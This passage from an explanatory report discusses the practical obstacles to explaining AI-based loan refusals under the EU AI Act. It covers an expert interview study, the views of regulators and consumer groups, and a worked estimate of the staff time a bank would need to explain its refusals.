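Dhaini and colleagues interviewed eight experts between December 2024 and March 2025, who saw practical obstacles to all this. Several said that the AI Act does not define what counts as a sufficient explanation. Some said that making a model easier to interpret reduces its accuracy, and others that few companies have the necessary skills. They called for sector-specific rules and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test their approach under an authority's supervision. Dhaini and colleagues had contacted 50 people, so the eight who agreed may not be typical.

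The complaint about vagueness is largely fair while the technical standards are still drafts. Nannini adds that national authorities differ in their resources and technical expertise, so the same letter might satisfy one authority but not another. But even without a numerical standard, a company can know that a customer who asks why it refused her should receive reasons that apply to her.

The claim about accuracy is weaker because it rests on the experts' opinions rather than measurements. A company should test the claim on its own data before using lost accuracy as a reason not to explain AI decisions.

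The cost depends on what the company does for each person. Nannini reports a concern that tailoring an explanation to every decision could become unmanageable for systems that make very many decisions. One proposed compromise is a general description for everyone and tailored reasons for decisions above a certain level of risk. BEUC wants companies to explain every decision with legal or similarly significant effects, even if nobody asks.

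Suppose the bank refuses 20,000 applications a year, 2 percent of the applicants ask for an explanation, and each reply takes two hours of staff time. The replies would take 800 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. Giving every refusal the same human review would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time jobs. But software can put tested reasons into all 20,000 refusal letters with a few runs of the model for each. The bank can therefore do what BEUC proposes and keep the second officer's review for people who ask for it.

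The fixed costs are harder to reduce. A lender with 500 refusals a year needs much the same tests, archive and contract terms as one with 20,000. The smaller lender could share some of the testing with other lenders that use the same supplier, but it would save more by choosing a model simple enough for its own staff to check.
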